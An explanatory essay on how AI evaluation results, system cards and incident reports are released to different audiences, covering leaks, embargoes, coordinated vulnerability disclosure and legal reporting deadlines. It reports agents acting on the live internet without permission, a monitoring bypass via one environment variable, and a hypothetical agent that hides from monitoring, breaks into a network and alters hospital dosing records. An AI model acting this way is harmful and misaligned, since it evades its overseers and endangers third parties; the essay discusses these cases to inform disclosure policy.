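# Releasing sensitive AI evaluation results to several audiences at once without early leaks

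## What a controlled release is and whom it serves

In a controlled release, the people who hold the results decide beforehand who will learn them, in what order and at what time. National statistics offices publish inflation figures this way, and listed companies do the same with their earnings. AI companies, outside evaluators and government testing institutes now face the same task with safety findings, because a trader or an attacker can benefit from knowing what a model can do while few others know it.

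On the evening of August 6, 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then unreleased. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model has critical cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

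Now suppose an outside evaluator had made the discovery while testing the model under contract. Several groups would have a reasonable claim to hear about it, but they couldn't all take priority. OpenAI would need to know because only it can lock the model down. A government would want to know before criminals or foreign services do. Firms whose software the model can break into would need to make repairs, and investors in those firms would have money at stake. Journalists would want to report the discovery. The public, whose banks and hospitals run on the software, perhaps has the strongest claim, though it is the least able to press it.

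### What gets released

Most such findings reach the public in an evaluation report, a system card or an incident report.

An evaluation report describes how a tester examined a model and how the model performed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also published the number of runs and the budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which readers need to tell a real difference from luck. Figures like these rank competing companies and can help an attacker decide which model is worth obtaining.

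A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the developer's own account of a model's evaluations and safeguards, usually published with the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), such a card covers known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance, and the company may update it later with new evaluations. People who read the card at different times may therefore see different results.

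An incident report is awkward to release because it involves victims, who would rather not learn of the incident from the press, and because it affects the reputation of everyone who took part. On July 28, 2026, AISI staff noticed unusual activity by AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) during a cyber test. Cyber Daily reported that the institute began an investigation within an hour and published its report on August 4. In 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge, an agent acted on the live internet without permission, taking 19 actions in all. In its *Incident Report*, AISI acknowledged that the targets were real people and organisations. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators suspected the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

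The publisher also chooses how much detail to give. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a company: no public mention of the review, a statement only that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing the broad lessons of risk models widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. The level of detail is a separate decision from timing, so a government may get forty pages and the public four at the same time.

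### What each audience would do with an early look

A developer that received the results would start fixing the problems they revealed. Once OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the tighter controls. A developer may also try to shape the text. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The companies are reasonably worried about trade secrets, but the facts that show how risky a model is can also be valuable to a rival.

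Governments can warn the operators of critical systems. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to share evaluation results with authorities when a model reaches a critical capability that poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that policy 50%, noting that the company keeps discretion over what it shares and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports. A government that knows of a model before launch can also restrict it. Semafor reported that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved.

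A government can also withhold the results. In October 2024 about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, in an exercise run under a programme of NIST, the US standards agency. The finished report never came out. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment, so the evidence for this motive comes only from anonymous accounts.

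Firms with vulnerable software would patch it, and attackers, who can work from the same text, would try to break in before the firms finished. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, describes harm reduction as a balance between letting defenders act and giving attackers a greater advantage.

Investors who saw the results early would trade on them. In March 2026 Fortune revealed that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos, a model with unusual cyber abilities, and shares in seven security companies then fell by between 5% and 11% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*). Anyone who had read the story an hour early could have sold their shares before the price fell.

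A journalist with early access would publish the results, because that is a journalist's job. Members of the public could do little with one extra day, but they are harmed when others get the results first, because everyone else may have traded on the results, softened them or quietly dropped them by the time the public reads them.

### The terms

The *release hour* is the set moment at which results become available to every intended audience.

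In an *equal-access release*, no outside audience sees the results before any other. OpenAI's post on Astra appears to be an example. The company addressed the public and the security community in a single open post, within a day of reaching its conclusion, and said testing with government agencies was still to come.

In a *staged release*, selected audiences hear before the public does. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Axios, as cited by Nolan, the company privately warned top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely in 2026. In April it gave the model to a group of large technology and security firms, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own software. It did not plan to make that version generally available.

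*Coordinated disclosure* is a narrower practice in which someone who finds a weakness privately tells those who can fix it, then publishes once they have had time to act. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a procedure in which the finder suggests a timeline, the two sides negotiate, and they publish jointly at an agreed time. If they cannot agree, the case may end in full disclosure. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found such a weakness while testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that anyone who changed a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads) could relabel an AI agent's traffic and route it around the monitoring entirely. Publishing this before a repair would give readers instructions for evading the monitoring. The date of a coordinated disclosure therefore depends on the repair, whereas a minister can see a report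 early even when there is nothing to repair.

An *advance copy* is any version of the results that a person outside the authoring team has before the release hour. The METR findings that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI saw before publication were advance copies. An *embargo* is an agreement by someone who receives results early not to publish, share or act on them before the release hour. A reporter who gets a system card on Monday and agrees to hold the story until ten on Wednesday is under embargo. A fund manager who agrees to the same terms would break them by selling shares based on the results before then, even without telling anyone.

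An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes a second report of a flaw already under embargo among its common problems. The person who makes that report may not have agreed to keep the flaw secret.

*Early extraction* means obtaining results from the publisher's own systems or suppliers before the release hour. It can happen even if the publisher has given no one early access and no one has promised to keep the results secret. On November 18, 2025, an X user posted a link to the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had not yet launched. The card was on a Google page, and the user also shared an archived copy that anyone could download, according to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025).

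### Three ways results get out early

Results can leak when a person passes them on, a system exposes them, or outsiders infer them from indirect signals. These leaks need very different remedies. For example, a confidentiality agreement won't fix a badly configured server.

People sometimes act on confidential information instead of sharing it. OpenAI fired an employee for allegedly using confidential company information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which cites Wired's reporting. In *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, Drew described four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. Four winning accounts are weak evidence of insider trading on their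 own, but the firing suggests that the suspicion has some basis.

Those bets are also a side signal, from which people can draw conclusions without seeing a secret document. Polymarket displays its users' trades, so a stranger with no contact inside OpenAI could notice money gathering on a date. Official notices can have the same effect. The US government's announcement of December 2, 2026, referred to the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic had yet to describe in their own statement.

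Exposure by a system takes a little more explaining, since it depends on how documents reach the web.

### How web publishing works

Staff usually write and store pages in a *content management system*, the software behind a company's blog or news site. Each page, image or PDF gets a *web address*. Anyone who requests that address receives the file, even if no page links to it, unless a permission check blocks them.

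Anthropic's draft post about Claude Mythos leaked at this point. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that the company's system made uploaded files public by default and typically gave them a public address. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at Cambridge, found close to 3,000 unpublished files in the store, which outsiders could search. Anthropic blamed "human error".

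The file is stored on an *origin server*, which Cloudflare's *What is an origin server?* defines as a computer running programs that listen for and answer requests from the internet. A single server would be slow for distant readers and could fail under heavy traffic, so large publishers put a *content delivery network* in front of it, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of the site's files and answer requests in its place. IBM's *What is a content delivery network (CDN)?* explains that this speeds up delivery and helps publishers control bandwidth costs. It also leaves copies on many machines, and deleting the original does not automatically delete them. Fortune (2026) reports that pre-release material from both Epic Games and Nintendo has leaked through delivery networks or staging servers, which hold a test version of a site.

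A *crawler* is a program that visits one web address after another and records what it finds, usually for a search engine or an archive. Many sites provide a sitemap, a file that lists their addresses for crawlers. In 2018, the names of new iPhones appeared in Apple's public sitemap hours before the launch, according to Fortune.

A *link preview* is the small box with a title and picture that appears when someone pastes a link into a chat. 9to5Mac's *Researchers demonstrate how link previews in apps can expose data from users* explains that the app has to open the link to make the preview. Some apps do this on their own servers, so a private link that an evaluator sends to one colleague may also reach the company that runs the app. The researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk raised this risk in The Hacker News (2020).

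Outsiders can also get results early through a *predictable release channel*, a place or time of publication that they can work out in advance, such as a web address that follows last year's pattern. The UK's November 2025 budget forecast could be read early through such a channel. The address of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* begins like the one from which the Gemini 3 Pro card leaked, so anyone who had kept the old address had a starting point for guessing the new one.

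### What a release should achieve

One aim of a controlled release is secrecy before the release time, so that only people the publisher chose learn the results early. Another is equal timing, which means that everyone due to receive the results at a given moment can open them at that moment. If a trader's page loads five minutes before a journalist's, the two have not had equal access, even if they were scheduled for the same time.

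Integrity means that the text people read is the text the publisher approved. Leaks make this harder to ensure. Two versions of Anthropic's draft post circulated, one calling the model "Mythos" and the other "Capybara", and the Capybara version still had "Claude Mythos" in its subtitle (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, posted a transcription of Google's test scores in which the science test GPQA Diamond became "GPOA Diamond". That error is harmless, but a wrong digit in a safety finding could mislead readers about a model's risks.

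The final aim is to be able to stop a release at the last minute or correct it afterwards. Google had taken down its web address before Kellogg posted the scores, but this made no difference because copies were already circulating.

These aims conflict. Half a million people might try to open a system card in the first minute. If the publisher puts the file on its origin server only at the release hour, the card stays secret until then, but the delivery network has no copies yet, so the requests overload one machine. Some readers get an error page while others, through luck or faster automated tools, are already trading. If the publisher loads copies onto the network the night before, everyone can open the card at once. But the text then spends the night on another company's machines, behind an access rule that must be configured correctly, and if an evaluator spots a mistake overnight, the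 publisher has to replace every copy instead of one. Which risk is worse depends on the finding. For a table of scores that may move a share price, unequal access in the first minutes is probably the greater harm. For a description of how to get around a safeguard, a slow page seems better than the risk of a leak.

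## Choosing one moment for everyone or a staged order

A statistics office would publish the table of scores to everyone at once. Nobody can improve a figure like last month's inflation by seeing it early, so early access only helps the person who gets it. A security researcher who had found the way around the safeguard would treat it like a software flaw and first tell the people who can repair it, since they may be able to do so before anyone exploits it.

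### Equal access in statistics and securities law

Until 2017 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) let ministers and officials see its figures 24 hours before publication to prepare statements and briefings. PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics* put the number of early readers at around 100, including the prime minister and some press officers. The head of the Royal Statistical Society, writing in The Conversation, counted 114 for one day's labour market figures. Research Professional News (2017) noted reports of suspicious market movements before several releases.

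From March 1, 2017, the ONS tried letting fewer people see its figures early, and for less time. By June 15 the National Statistician had given up on this approach. Pullinger (2017), in *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS*, wrote that the changes were not dealing with the risks, and that early access damaged public trust more than it benefited the public. Early access ended on July 1. His argument holds even if nobody catches a leaker, because if a hundred people have a figure the day before and the market moves, the public can't tell whether one of them talked.

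Norgrove (2017), chair of the UK Statistics Authority, replied in *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* that ministers should not see statistics before Parliament and the public do. The ONS still allows exceptions but publishes each one, including an exchange of letters with the Bank of England about labour market data. The change covered only the ONS, and in 2017 other government departments were still showing ministers their own figures early.

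Listed companies in the United States have a similar legal duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000. The SEC's *Final Rule* was aimed at companies that give important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who "may well trade" on it. Under *§ 243.100 General rule regarding selective disclosure* in the eCFR, the official online code of federal rules, a company that does this on purpose must tell the public at the same moment, and one that does it by accident must do so promptly.

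eCFR's *§ 243.101 Definitions* gives "promptly" an outer limit: 24 hours after a senior official learns of the slip, or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. Suppose an employee lets a bad safety result slip to an analyst, and a senior official finds out at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday. The company has until 2 p.m. on Wednesday. If the official finds out at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the limit is the opening of trading on Monday. In both cases the company must publish sooner if it reasonably can.

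Regulation FD leaves a good deal of room for staged release. It exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, and to lawyers, bankers and others who already owe the company a duty of confidence. It also doesn't restrict disclosures to governments, journalists or software makers, unless they hold the company's shares and seem likely to trade. A listed AI company can therefore warn a security agency without publishing the warning at the same time. The regulation covers only companies with registered securities and the people who speak for them, so it usually doesn't apply to outside evaluators. If an evaluator told a hedge fund about a bad score, the fund could profit just as if the developer had told it, but only other laws could apply.

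### What an early look is worth

From 2007 to 2013, traders could openly buy early access to the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index, which moved markets, and this allowed economists to measure the value of early access. The university bases the index on a survey of American households. Thomson Reuters, a news and data company, paid the university more than $1 million for the exclusive right to distribute it. About a dozen high-speed trading clients each paid over $6,000 a month to receive the index at 9:54:58 a.m. Other subscribers got it at 9:55:00, and the university posted it on its website at 10:00.

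*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examined 54 of these releases between January 2009 and June 2013 by tracking S&P 500 futures, which are contracts whose price follows an index of large US companies. On a day without news, an average of 87 contracts traded each second. On release days, an average of 2,855 contracts, worth about $175 million, traded in the second that began at 9:54:58. When the released figure was worse than forecast, the price fell by 0.104% in that second, and 89% of the fall came in the first fifth of a second. The price had finished adjusting by 9:55:00, so subscribers who got the figure then could no longer profit from it.

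Each contract covered about $61,000 of shares. A trader who sold just before an average fall therefore gained roughly $64 per contract, or $64,000 per thousand contracts.

Yet Hu and colleagues concluded that the early look made the market work better. They compared releases of the Michigan index with releases of two business surveys that everyone received at once, and with Michigan releases after July 2013, when Thomson Reuters suspended the early look under pressure from New York's attorney general. With the early look, prices settled sooner and fluctuated less. The fast traders spent two seconds trading mostly with each other, so they had no advantage by the time everyone else arrived. When everyone receives the number at once, fast machines still read it first, but they trade against slower people.

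This is a real problem for equal access, but I would be very cautious about applying the result to AI reports.

It depends on the head start lasting only two seconds, and on ordinary investors knowing to stay out of the market until it ends. According to the paper itself, most people learned of the arrangement from front-page articles in 2013. In *Tiered Information Disclosure*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied individual shares during the same two seconds and found that traders who acted on the early number made substantial profits.

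Longer documents take longer to digest. For a time, the SEC's system sent company filings to a small group of investors before the public, with a head start that varied at random. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, by Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, used this as a natural experiment and found that informed traders took minutes, not seconds, to move the filings' contents into share prices, and that prices reflected more of the information when the head start was longer. A system card is more like a company filing than a single index number, so a leak an hour early is probably worth much more than one two seconds early.

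Economists can also look for leaks by checking for price drift, where a price starts moving in the direction of the news before anyone should have it. Rice Business, published by Rice University's business school, describes a study of earnings press releases that some subscribers could read early. In the 15 minutes before the public got the releases, prices moved and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, a sign of greater uncertainty. Hu and colleagues found no significant drift in the ten minutes or so before the Michigan index went to the paying traders, so the number had apparently stayed secret until then. An AI publisher could run the same check on the shares of companies its report affects. Drift alone doesn't prove a leak, because good forecasters can also move a price in the right direction.

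### Defenders first in software security

Security researchers used to let the software maker choose when to publish a flaw. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, describes more than a decade of this practice, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came. A company had little reason to hurry while it believed that the flaw was known only to a researcher who would keep it private.

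Google's Project Zero set a 90-day deadline for fixing the flaws it reported, after which it would publish the details even if no fix existed. By July 2025, software makers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws reported under this policy on time. One company responded 40% faster than before. Google extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, for which it allowed 216 days.

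A deadline only works if the researcher is willing to publish an unrepaired flaw. Project Zero defended this seemingly reckless practice by saying that such cases were rare and that a report usually described only one part of a full attack. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in, which was a reasonable argument while few people had that skill.

### How AI shortens the wait

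Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in that time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%.

Suppose instead that a new person finds the flaw every 90 days on average. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that someone else has found it by day *t* is 1 − e^(−t/90), which is 28% by day 30 and 63% by day 90. These figures only illustrate how much the rate matters, since nobody knows the true rate for flaws that AI can find.

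There are signs that it has risen. In April 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers check out without paying, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* also describes a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. Its finder had agreed to a five-day embargo with the groups that distribute Linux, but other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours, when none of the distributors had a fix ready.

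A repair also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Anand did this with security updates to React, a widely used tool for building websites, and with a language model's help had a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced people days.

Two organisations shortened their disclosure periods in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would cut the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install repairs, reasoning that attackers can now learn the details of a flaw from its repair almost at once. It chose a gradual schedule because software makers had objected that a sudden change would expose flaws they couldn't yet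 repair. They also feared that companies would neglect worse flaws reported by others, or give up on the deadline altogether.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day timeline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery but gave no figure. It will still withhold full technical details after a repair, but for 30 days instead of 45, so the two organisations disagree about whether secrecy is useful once a repair is out. In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the company's timelines open-ended by default because complex flaws might need longer collaboration.

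The broadest data so far don't show the collapse that Anand describes. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 public records of software flaws and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to repair and from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Those records are better evidence about the typical flaw than a few striking cases, but they can miss undetected attacks and may lag behind the newest models. The case for shorter periods therefore rests largely on what attackers will soon be able to do.

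Shorter periods also create a problem, because AI finds flaws faster than people repair them. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2, and knew of repairs for 629, about one in eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a lower count of 217, which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck took from Anthropic's public register. Many of the reports were recent, so one in eight is not a final success rate, but it is far below Project Zero's 95.5%. It may no longer be safe to assume that few flaws will reach the deadline unrepaired. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

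An evaluator can help maintainers by sending fewer, better-checked reports and proposing a fix with each one. Keeping the findings secret for longer would also help them, but it would give other people more time to find the same flaws.

### Sorting a report part by part

An AI evaluation often contains market news and security news in the same document, so neither custom suits the whole of it. The publisher can split the report into parts that make sense on their own, and ask three questions about each:

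1. Does it harm anyone if some outsiders learn this before others?
2. Does it harm anyone if the public learns this, and will that harm ever end?
3. Who could do something useful with it, and how long would they need?

If part of the results is harmful only when some people learn it early, everyone should receive it at the release hour. If publishing a part would be harmful until a problem is fixed, the people who can fix it should hear first, with a fixed date for publication. If publishing it would always be harmful, the publisher should leave it out of the public version and give it only to people who need it for repairs or checking. A part that would do no harm if learned early or made public can come out at any time. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents may override these choices.

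When it is unclear whether publishing part of the results would cause harm, it is usually safer to hold that part back, since the publisher can add it later but can't recall it. However, a company might call a result harmful just because it is embarrassing, so the publisher should write down what the harm is, who would suffer it and when to review the decision.

The harm from publishing test questions, for example, doesn't end. AI companies train models on text copied from public web pages, so a later model may learn the questions and answers and score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The evaluator can instead publish the number of questions, the subjects, the scoring rules and a few examples it no longer uses, while a second evaluator checks the full set in private.

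Deciding whether to publish attack details takes more judgement. If an attack defeats the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix them for every user at once. After the fix, a description of the attack may be safe to publish, provided the attack doesn't also work on other models. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't fix the copies people already have. A working attack may therefore stay useful for years, and scrapers will preserve the description even if the evaluator later regrets publishing it.

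The publisher should then read all the public parts together, as an attacker would. An attacker may need only a product name in a footnote and a score for one type of attack to work out what to target with a model.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has tested an unreleased model from a listed company. The model broke into a test network in 7 of 10 attempts. During the attempts, it found a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program. The evaluator's report includes working code for the attack. It also names three companies that sell products containing the program and 40 organisations that use those products.

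| Part | Harm from early knowledge | Harm from public knowledge | Who can act | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Traders could profit | None if it doesn't reveal the flaw | The developer, by restricting the model | Everyone at the release hour; the developer earlier, in confidence |
| Method, without test questions | Little | None | Researchers, by checking it | With the score or before it |
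| Working attack | Attackers could use it | High until users install the repair; the code may stay dangerous | The three sellers | Sellers at once; a description after the deadline; the code never |
| Names of the sellers | Traders and attackers could use them | High until a repair exists | Sellers, then their customers | With the repair, or at the deadline |
| Names of the 40 users | Attackers would have a list of targets | Lasts while any of them remains exposed | Each organisation | Each hears privately about itself; the list never |

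On day 0 the evaluator sends the attack to the three sellers with a 30-day deadline. It leaves out the score and the name of the model, which the sellers don't need in order to repair their products. A seller's staff could still trade on news of the flaw, so the message should say that the information is confidential and may affect share prices.

The difficult choice is whether to hold the score until the flaw is repaired. If the evaluator holds it for 30 days, it could leak in that time. But announcing that a model has found an unknown flaw may send attackers looking for it. In 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within a week of doing so, because it thinks that fact alone is of little use to an attacker. That seems less safe now that an attacker can use a model to search a named program for flaws. In this case, the evaluator could publish the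 score and method without naming the program on day 3, once the developer has checked them for errors. If the score makes no sense without the program's name, the evaluator should hold it until the repair.

The 40 users could protect themselves by disconnecting the program, but telling them all on day 0 would create 40 more chances of a leak. They can usually wait for the repair. If attackers are already using the flaw, the evaluator should warn the users at once to disconnect the program, without explaining how the attack works. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of seven days in such cases.

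On day 30 the evaluator names the sellers and describes the flaw. If one seller has almost finished a repair, the evaluator might allow another 14 days, as Anthropic's policy does. The evaluator should set this rule before day 0, or every seller will ask for an exception.

### Who gets to hear first

Staged release gives a head start to whoever the publisher picks, and AI companies have tended to pick large firms and friendly governments. Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing is one example. The US government also heard early about the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. A small software company in Nairobi hears last, even though it may face the same attackers.

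Project Zero's experience gives this objection some support. By default, it does not share its reports with other organisations affected by a flaw, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

The best reply is that the makers of widely used software protect other people when they repair it. If a browser company fixes its browser, the firm in Nairobi gets the repair too. Some evidence also suggests that the Glasswing companies had more to repair. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) classifies flaws by whether AI is good at finding that type. Such flaws made up 36.3% of those published for Glasswing firms between January 2024 and September 2026, compared with 19.8% for 26 comparison firms outside China. The programme itself may explain part of the difference, since Glasswing firms were using Mythos to search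 for flaws during some of those months.

This reply justifies giving early notice to people or organizations of any size if they can fix the problem. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program should hear before a large bank that only runs it. A fixed deadline limits how long anyone keeps the advantage. The publisher can also name the early recipients afterwards, as the ONS does with its exceptions.

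Recipients should be free to warn others responsibly. Glasswing's original terms required partners to keep findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says financial regulators had been privately pressing for this.

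Governments are harder to deal with because a state that defends its own networks may also break into other people's. Knowing about an unrepaired flaw helps with both, and the publisher can't check how an agency uses that knowledge. The publisher can give governments only the details their defenders need, tell several countries at the same time, and refuse to let any of them delay publication. A country that no AI company considers friendly would still find out last, which is another reason to keep the deadline short.

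## Legal deadlines and contracts with outside evaluators

The evaluator in the file-transfer example chose its own 30-day deadline, but the law may require a developer whose model has harmed someone to tell a government office within days or hours. Contracts also limit evaluators' choices. For instance, an evaluator who works inside an AI company usually has to show the company its report before anyone else reads it.

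### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

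In California, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all of this in a system card. It therefore can't delay the summary until after launch, though it can keep the full evaluation private.

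The developer may remove text from the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that New York's rules are similar because the governor signed the act on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

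Governments receive incident reports and mostly keep them confidential. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature's bill *Artificial intelligence models large developers* exempts them from the public records law. The state may still pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

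California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers tampering with a model, theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over it, but only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company's network without injuring anyone may therefore fall outside the definition.

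New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that discovers an incident and takes three weeks to determine that it was a critical safety incident could report it on day 24 and meet New York's deadline, but would miss California's by nine days.

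California and New York require the same four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model (CounselStack for California, IRMI for New York). One page can therefore meet both states' requirements. New York's new office may also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

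The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines in days for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, so Meta has the general duty without the fixed deadlines.

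Companies that signed the code also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They publish a summary only if the public needs it to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken safeguards. The Act binds the authorities to confidentiality.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Who must receive it | Deadline |
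|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deploying a new frontier model | The public | By deployment |
| SB 53 | Changing the company's published safety framework | The public | 30 days |
| SB 53 | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Normally every 3 months |
| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An authority that can act, such as the police | 24 hours |
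| RAISE, from January 1, 2027 | Determining that a critical safety incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code | Learning that the model was involved in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code | The same for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code | The same for a death | AI Office | 10 days |
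| EU code | The same for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | AI Office | 15 days |
| EU code | Sending a first report on an incident that remains unresolved | AI Office | Update at least every 4 weeks |
| EU code | Resolving the incident | AI Office | Final report within 60 days |

These duties fall on developers. An outside evaluator who discovers an incident has no deadline under any of the three laws, but California and New York both accept reports from members of the public. An evaluator's contract should state explicitly that the evaluator may make such reports.

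### One incident, several clocks

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code uses a coding agent for routine work inside the company. The agent hides its activity from the company's monitoring and breaks into the network of a firm that runs software for hospitals in California and the Netherlands.

Staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. This starts California's 15-day reporting deadline and the EU's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. At 5 p.m. on Wednesday, the developer's safety team determines that the break-in was a critical safety incident, which starts New York's 72-hour deadline. At noon on Thursday, the software firm finds that the agent changed records hospitals use to set drug doses. Patients may now be in immediate danger, so the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can protect them.

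The legal limits fall in this order: Friday at noon for the authority protecting patients, Saturday for the EU and New York, and March 16 for California's Office of Emergency Services. A sensible developer would send its notices in a different order:

1. On Monday morning it phones the software firm, which can shut the agent out and check its records. None of the deadlines in the table covers the victim.
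2. On Thursday, within minutes of learning about the doses, it warns the hospitals and the health authorities in both places.
3. On Friday it sends written reports to the AI Office, New York and California together.
4. It tells the public once the hospitals have corrected the records, perhaps on Monday, March 8.

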